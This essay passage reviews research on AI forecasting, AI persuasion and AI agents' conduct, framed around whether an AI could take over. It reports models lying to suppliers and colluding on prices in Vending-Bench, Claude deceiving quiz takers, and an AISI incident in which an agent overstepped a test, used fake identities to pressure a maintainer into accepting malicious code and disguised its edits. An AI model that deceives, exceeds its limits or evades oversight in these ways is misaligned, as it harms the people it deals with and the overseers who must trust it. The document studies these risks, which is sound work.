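ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its scale, which the economist Tim Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, matches the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is an average Brier score.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench score |
|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 50 |
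| Ordinary language model | just over 61 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Always certain and always right | 100 |

Someone who gave a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9. As Harford says, that is much better than guessing but a long way from omniscience.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, notes as a caveat that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so they and the current systems answered different questions. The institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

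Some of the test questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Forecasters in the test see that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had demonstrably beaten the price they were shown. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So parity between people and machines on these questions may partly reflect that both stay near the market price.

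Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to news. The company says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion and admits that the sample is small.

There is also evidence that AI forecasts contain information that market prices don't reflect. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater did worse than heavily traded markets, but averaging its forecasts with the market price did better than the market price alone.

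### How much room is left above the best people

If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, AI will match them and then stop improving. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study *Prediction Without Markets*, expects roughly this. The study compared prediction markets with simple methods for forecasting American football, baseball and cinema takings. The markets' typical error was smaller, but only by about 3% for sport and 6% for films.

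In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares most predictions worth making to predicting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is close to a coin flip, and he thinks even a very capable AI could do little better than give the higher-ranked team about a 60% chance. He expects AI forecasting to become only slightly superhuman.

Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that an improvement of a small percentage can be a large advance. In the football data, taking account of how often each team had won cut the error by 0.8 percentage points compared with knowing only which team was at home. Switching to the market cut it by another 0.4 points, half as much as knowing how good the teams were.

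He also argues that sport is a poor guide because leagues design it to be unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts, for example, keep teams evenly matched. Good forecasters improve on a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, and by 0.13 on the mostly geopolitical questions that Metaculus puts to its professionals.

The 2010 study had already addressed this objection by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, which are easier to predict. The best market's typical error was 13.0 points and the simple win-loss model's was 13.5, so the market's advantage was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, because the Metaculus questions turned out to be much more predictable.

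Irreducible error probably varies widely between questions. Alexander gives the example of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Nobody can answer that with near certainty today, but someone who understood both AI and economics extremely well might be able to.

To estimate how well AI could forecast, he uses a scale on which GPT-4 and the average person score about 0, professional forecasters about 35, and a perfect forecaster about 100. He puts the best specialised AI at 30. He makes three guesses at the highest score any AI could reach, and works out what each would mean for a question that a prediction market prices at 50%. The last column shows the AI's average forecast when the event happens.

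| Assumption | Highest score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| AI improves on Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier professionals | 65 | 56% |
| People are as far from perfect forecasting as from perfect chess | 85 | 62% |

For the chess figure, Alexander starts with the handicap that a program can now give a top player, about 2.4 pawns. He rounds this to three pawns, about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes that forecasting can still improve by three times the gap between Samotsvety and ordinary professionals.

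Moving from 50% to 54% is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because the 54% is an average that includes the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI assigns 64% to half of the questions that the market prices at 50% and 36% to the other half, and these probabilities are correct. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. Such an AI would pick the correct side 64 times in 100 on questions where the market could do no better than chance. At the highest of the three ceilings, it would do so about 75 times in 100.

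These are rough estimates, made before the September cup result. Alexander calls some of the inputs napkin maths and says he relied on AI for part of it. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps don't represent equal gains in accuracy. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

The September result also does not settle which ceiling is right, since a machine would match people first whether it then passed them or levelled off. Alexander gives the bots' rate of improvement as 0.9 points a month. If that rate continued, a system at 30 would pass the professionals in about six months but would need nearly two and a half years to reach even the lowest ceiling.

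### Has the 2025 prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and so far it hasn't. AI has caught up with trained people much faster than early 2025 results suggested, but the professional team was still marginally ahead in summer 2026. The prediction was about trained people, especially teams, whereas the cup was a contest between individuals, many of them untrained.

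The contests haven't tested the prediction in its full form either. Metaculus combines the professionals' separate forecasts with a formula, and a team whose members argued might do better. The contests also don't pit bots against a team set up to use AI tools. The evidence from Bridgewater suggests that combining sources can help, and pooled human and model forecasts of experiments have also beaten either alone.

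However, the prediction becomes weaker the more help the people get. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "simple automated tools", which presumably don't include a leading AI forecaster. If they did, people could always match the machine by copying its answer, and the prediction could never fail. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as overconfidence, which matters because a machine might gain a steady lead just by avoiding them.

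Their explanation is less secure than their prediction. If Samotsvety consistently beats ordinary professionals, then ordinary professionals aren't at the limit. Alexander puts the team at 40 to 50 on his scale, although the higher figure comes from the team's own account of its record. Clear and repeated wins by bots over such a team would count heavily against the prediction, and several years of near-ties would support it.

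Alexander regards forecasting as a good test of whether AI will stop near the human level in other skills too. Reeves disagrees. He expects AI to improve little on the best human forecasters because chance plays such a large part in forecasting, but he thinks it will far surpass us at most other things. He compares a machine's failure to beat people at forecasting to its failure to beat them at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

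### What an optimiser could do with it

Forecasting skill would help a paperclip maximiser choose between plans. If it could estimate how a parliament would probably vote, or whether a company would run out of money, it could drop the plans most likely to fail. Even if it were only as accurate as human forecasters, it would benefit from forecasting faster and more cheaply. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, while a human superforecaster may need weeks. A machine could check thousands of possibilities and update its forecasts every day.

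It could also earn a limited amount of money this way. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and competitors had arrived with similar systems.

Forecasting contests test a limited kind of foresight. The questions have definite answers, usually within months, and plenty of public information bears on them. A planner might instead need to predict whether a particular engineer is becoming suspicious of a particular machine, which newspapers don't report. The questions also rarely cover the effects of the forecaster's own actions, which a planner would need to predict.

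Long-range forecasts remain almost untested. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring about the systems' competence, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can check them before 2040.

People could use the same forecasting systems to defend themselves, since several companies already sell them. But a maximiser could request a forecast for each step of its own plan, while its opponents could request forecasts only for plans they had already imagined. Alexander expects better forecasters to be better at spotting dangers nobody has thought to ask about, but a contest with questions set in advance doesn't measure that ability.

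## Experiments on persuading people

Persuasion, unlike forecasting, requires changing what someone else thinks or does. Barak and Edelman doubt that machines will have much advantage at this, and Narayanan and Kapoor share that doubt when it means persuading people to act against their own interests.

Most experiments on AI persuasion have a similar design. People rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed law, from 0 to 100. Some then discuss it with a persuader while others chat about something neutral, and everyone rates the statement again. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the persuader's group ends at 55 and the other at 42, the persuader's effect is 13 points.

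### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recorded their plans in advance and ran four experiments, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, listeners discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

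The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average.

| Human persuaders | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers, most with thousands of conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

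The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and the most persuasive of them won £1,000. Even so, no debater reliably did better than the AI. Among listeners who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each listener a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

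### More information, delivered faster

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each. The AI wrote 294 words per message in less than a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg's team tried to improve the debaters and slowed down the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. They shifted opinions by 9.7 points, 4.1 points less than the AI did in the same experiment. The estimated gain from coaching was about one point, which could be due to chance.

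The researchers also limited some of the AI models to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. The estimated difference between these models and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

If the AI had won by understanding its listeners better, it should have kept some of its lead when slowed to human speed, but it kept none. The slowed AI even wrote slightly more than the debaters, because its conversations lasted longer. Multiplying average message length by the average number of turns gives about 350 words per conversation for the slowed AI, 280 for the coached debaters and 1,900 for the unrestricted AI.

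The number of checkable factual claims follows the same pattern. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for it, no clear difference between AI and people remained. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation, so they tied with the slowed AI with far fewer claims. Perhaps they chose their claims better or had some other skill that the AI lacked.

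These results count against Hanania's first claim, that manipulating people requires a better model of them than they have of each other. The AI was more persuasive than experts but showed no sign of understanding listeners better than the experts did. The results don't refute his second claim, that no machine could have such a model, because the AI's advantage seems to have come from something other than a better model, like that of the rock-paper-scissors player who is fast enough to see the opponent's hand.

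Listeners' ratings make this a little less clear-cut. Slowing the AI took about 12 points out of 100 off their ratings of how much they had learned, and about 7 off their ratings of how well they felt understood. Choosing which facts to present may also require some idea of what will persuade people. And the AI matched coached champions when it argued at their pace, which suggests that its model of its listeners, whatever form it takes, is already good enough for expert-level argument.

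More text doesn't always make an AI more persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue with people about conspiracy theories those people believed. Halving the length of the AI's replies didn't weaken its persuasive effect, and neither did replacing the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

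The two results may be compatible. Hackenburg's team cut the AI's messages to less than a fifth of their usual length, a much larger reduction than in the conspiracy experiments. In the conspiracy experiments, each person had also written down their reasons for believing the theory, so the AI could answer them. A few relevant facts may then be as persuasive as many general ones. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as effective as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

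It is also unclear whether information explains the donations, because the researchers slowed the AI only in conversations about policy. A related study suggests that it may not. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

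The second petition experiment compared eight strategies. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies added 23.7. Across strategies and models, the effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with a petition, but mostly gained signatures from people who already supported it.

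### Does it help to know the listener?

Experiments on personalisation, which means tailoring a message to what is known about its recipient, test more directly how much understanding a listener helps to persuade them, but the results conflict.

The best-known positive result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, who published the final version in 2025. Participants debated online with a person or with GPT-4, and some of these opponents received anonymised information about the participant. GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human opponent without it, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). That would raise an even chance of persuading someone to about 64%.

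This comparison changes two things at once, since one opponent is a machine with personal information and the other is a person without it. A cleaner test is to give the same machine personal information in some conversations and not in others.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personalised persuasion with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. In the simplest method, the model saw the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. More elaborate methods added nine facts such as age, gender and party, and trained the model to use them. On average, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

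Listeners also reveal a lot about themselves during the conversation. If someone says they oppose a tax because their brother runs a small shop, even a model with no personal file can answer that concern. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a file adds to a conversation, and don't show that responding to the individual is worthless.

Information about the recipient might matter more for messages sent without a conversation, but those results are mixed too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised more in donations than general ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than general ones, so a persuader with a poor model of someone may do better with a general appeal. Dalmiere and colleagues found that GPT-4's personalised texts on ten political questions changed opinions no more than a neutral text.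 *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation.

This fits the earlier finding that brief descriptions of people barely help language models predict what those people will do. Months of observing one person might help more, but none of these experiments tested that.

A general model of listeners does seem to help. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models but less than one point to that of commercial ones. The second model is a human model, but it tended to pick replies with more factual claims, so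 it may have partly learned that factual claims are persuasive.

### Model size, training and accuracy

The 2025 study suggests that persuasiveness does not grow rapidly with general capability. Rapid growth might make a much more capable system nearly irresistible, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a persuasive effect only about 1.6 points larger. If the pattern continued beyond the models tested, a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2 points. The trend is a straight line only when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so each further point requires several times as much computing power as the one before.

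Training methods can matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Hackenburg's team found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness among commercial models. The reply-picking model raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the weaker version of GPT-4o. Greater intelligence therefore wouldn't necessarily make an optimiser a great persuader, but someone could train a fairly small system to be a good one.

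*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies. In its first experiment, conversations with AI increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a human advocate. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest.

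The human video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical AI conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from the persuader or the format. In the 2025 study, a conversation with an AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The AI's effect in Chen and colleagues' immigration test was about 50% larger than the video's, so the format alone could account for the gap. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was more than twice their estimate for a human video, which came from an earlier study.

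They also found that telling models to concentrate on information didn't make them more persuasive overall. It made Claude slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 considerably less so. The value of this strategy may therefore depend on how well a model carries it out.

Persuasive models are often less accurate. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' factual claims were rated accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions. But lying doesn't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

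In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who rely on their own impression of honesty would therefore have little protection against a machine willing to deceive them.

### When listeners have something to lose

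A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that it has much bearing on a takeover. Participants lose nothing by changing their rating of a policy. Most of the experiments also involve strangers exchanging text for a few minutes, and people might persuade better in person or when the listener already trusts them. None of these experiments shows anyone being led into a serious act against their own interest.

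People donated money they could have kept, so they weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But the most anyone could give was £1, and the money went to a well-known charity that many listeners would have been happy to support. Giving 20 pence more to Save the Children doesn't show that someone would hand over their savings or disable a safety system.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people can be persuaded against their own interest. Participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person also paid to succeed, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

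| Quiz takers' situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude's deception lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, almost twice as much as human deception. It therefore cost people money, though very little. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than people at deceiving but not clearly better overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confident wording, such as "completely" and "totally", may have helped. Hackenburg's team found no sign of this in contests with experts, where the AI used fewer such words than people did.

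Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read one-sided information cards. Some versions of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others had the same goal but instructions not to deceive.

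Talking to the model usually changed opinions more than reading the cards, but it clearly made people more willing to commit money only in the investment task, where they decided whether to invest a bonus of about £1 in imaginary funds. In the policy conversations, the instructed model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies and the other version in 8.8%, yet the two were about equally effective. Counting a model's manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

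Part of the gap in the evidence is unavoidable because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause real harm to find out whether an AI could. So the lack of an experiment in which an AI persuades people to hand over their savings is weak evidence that an AI couldn't do it.

People can also be manipulated into acting against their interests without realising it. An engineer who approves a misleading safety report thinks she is doing her job. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers while trying to earn money. Sceptics have a stronger case about acts that look dangerous to the person asked to do them, which these experiments do not test.

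### Hidden persuasion and lasting effects

In the experiments so far, researchers arranged for people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built an assistant that 3,160 Americans used for ordinary tasks for about three months. During the last eight weeks, the assistant argued against some users' views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

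| Type of persuasion | Change in opinion (standard deviations) | Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Among those who received the arguments, the estimated effect was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. The mentions typically took up 54 words of a conversation, compared with 212 in the open-persuasion group. People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to say the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

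This is the best support here for the sceptics. It suggests a machine hiding its aims would have to either risk discovery or give up much of the information that makes AI persuasive. Velez and colleagues add that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could look for it by comparing its answers over time.

The result applies less well to an AI that people consult about the subject it is trying to mislead them about. A chatbot has to wait for someone to mention basic income, but an engineer who asks an AI whether a system is safe has already raised the subject and expects a long, detailed answer.

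The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Listeners from the contests with experts answered another survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI did not give a clearly larger share of a new £1 bonus than the others.

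How much this protects people depends on the plan. A machine that needs a single signature only has to keep one person persuaded until they sign. To win an election, it would have to keep millions of voters on its side until polling day, and it might have to talk to them repeatedly. It is unclear whether the effects would build up, because nobody in these experiments had repeated, openly persuasive conversations on one subject over several months.

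### When someone answers back

In these experiments, each listener heard from one persuader at a time, and nobody argued the other side. In practice, voters hear from rival parties, and an engineer can ask a colleague. If both sides used equally capable AI, the advantage of supplying more facts might largely cancel out, leaving the listener to judge two long lists of claims.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers limited evidence on this. When AI debaters spoke in turn on subjective questions, the second speaker had an advantage. The debaters were also more persuasive when defending positions that matched the views they had expressed beforehand. The paper presents this as support for the idea that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. That would favour people defending themselves against a deceptive machine, provided someone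 knows there is a lie to refute.

People can also learn to resist an AI persuader. At the start of Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude was about 13 percentage points ahead of human persuaders in getting people to choose its answer, but that lead shrank by about one point with each question. Its influence fell mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They didn't become similarly wary of human persuaders. A machine that deceived people often enough to be caught would therefore lose some of its influence, even when it argued for something true.

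Knowledge helps as well. In the contests with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An engineer checking an AI's work would usually know far more about it than a member of the public knows about a policy proposal. She could also ask for a second opinion, though one from another copy of the same AI might not be independent of the first.

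## What AI agents pursuing goals have done to people

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told a model whom to persuade and of what. An AI agent works through many steps on its own, using tools such as email and a web browser, and decides for itself whether and how to deal with the people it meets. Testers have given agents a goal and recorded how the agents treated real or simulated people. Customers easily fooled the early agents. Some later ones lied to suppliers and rivals, and one tried to trick a software maintainer. None of these cases required an unusual understanding of people.

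### A shop that customers could talk into losses

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the office chat system. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave.

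Claudius lost money, Anthropic reports. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave away several items, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

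A shopkeeper with a good model of these customers would have expected them to exploit the discounts. But Claudius could acknowledge the problem and still didn't stop offering them. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to say yes. If so, the losses came partly from that willingness, and not only from a failure to predict people.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools and another agent acting as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent, built on the same model as Claudius, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

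Employees continued to fool the agents. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted the claim and later announced that Mihir, the employee who had suggested the name, was the actual chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, testing the system in their newsroom, also found ways to get free goods.

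These customers tried unusually hard to trick the shopkeeper, but a machine trying to take over anything would face more determined opponents. The models are also at least a year old, so their gullibility isn't good evidence about current ones.

### Lying to simulated suppliers

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one year to make money. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts, which resembles the maximiser's goal of making a single number as high as possible. The agent finds suppliers and bargains with them by email. Some try to cheat it, and others go out of business.

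All three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda and had asked for a price of $1.00 but not got it. It told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

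Models also compete with one another in Vending-Bench Arena. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with rivals and paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games. Inc. reports that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, organised a price cartel and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers while keeping its cheap ones secret. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

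An agent that invents a rival's quote only has to predict that a supplier will lower the price to avoid losing a customer, which any guide to bargaining explains. The lie worked here on a simulated supplier, but a real wholesaler would know the market and could ask to see an invoice. The simulated customers are even less like people, because their purchases depend on factors such as price, season and weather, so a large profit shows little about how well a model predicts shoppers. Lying was also unnecessary, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money, $15,515 on average, and never lied.

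Doubting that people are real can also hurt an AI agent's performance. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2 in a vending-machine test. The model recognised that it was being tested, recalled from a published paper how the simulated demand worked, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were staged. But it placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th.

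### Fifteen businesses with real customers

Andon Labs then had agents run businesses with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each thought up and ran five online businesses, selling things such as funeral programmes and translations. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help, and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. All fifteen businesses lost money.

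| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. The fifteen businesses made only twelve sales, which suggests that these models can't yet tell what strangers will buy. However, a person's new online shop might not sell much in its first three days either, and no people ran businesses under the same rules for comparison. The rules also banned unsolicited approaches to customers, so the agents had to rely on advertisements and websites instead of the long, fact-filled conversations in which AI has out-persuaded experts.

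### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026 that agents in one of its tests had taken action against real people. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the public doesn't use these models in either of those conditions. It hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they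 needed.

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs it found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the model's behaviour as severe.

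Without being told to deceive anyone, the model identified the need for a person's approval as an obstacle and used deception to get it. Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals would lead us to expect this kind of behaviour, though here it came from a limited task rather than an unlimited desire for paperclips.

This behaviour was less impressive as a display of skill. People often go along with what others seem to want, and fraudsters were inventing supporters long before language models existed. The maintainer wasn't taken in, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure environment built for such files. Both were on their guard, and two such cases can't show how often the same approach would succeed. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

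### How often agents behave like this

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. However, all the runs used the same sort of difficult task under the same unusual conditions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give AISI's fuller analysis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent had already failed at a cybersecurity task several times and could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, more than any of the other seven models. The table shows the results for five of those models alongside their records as shopkeepers.

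| Model | Average balance in Vending-Bench 2 | Did Andon Labs see it lie to suppliers? | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No | 0% |

The model at the top of the table, which ran its shop honestly, attacked outsiders far more often than the two models that lied to suppliers. How a model behaves in one staged setting is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in another, and none of these percentages is an estimate of how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

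The figures are harder still to interpret because some models suspected that the tests weren't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still reports that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models often suspected they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

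Other developers have had comparable incidents, but the best documented ones also happened during tests. Anthropic describes cases in which it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. AISI also cites incidents at OpenAI and Meta that began with cybersecurity tests.

In August 2026, AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is mildly reassuring, since models on general release have safeguards that the testers had removed. But AISI discovered its own incident only because security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system, after the agents had been active for about three days. Someone running an agent at home or in a small business might not notice such a data flow.

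### Understanding people and caring what they want

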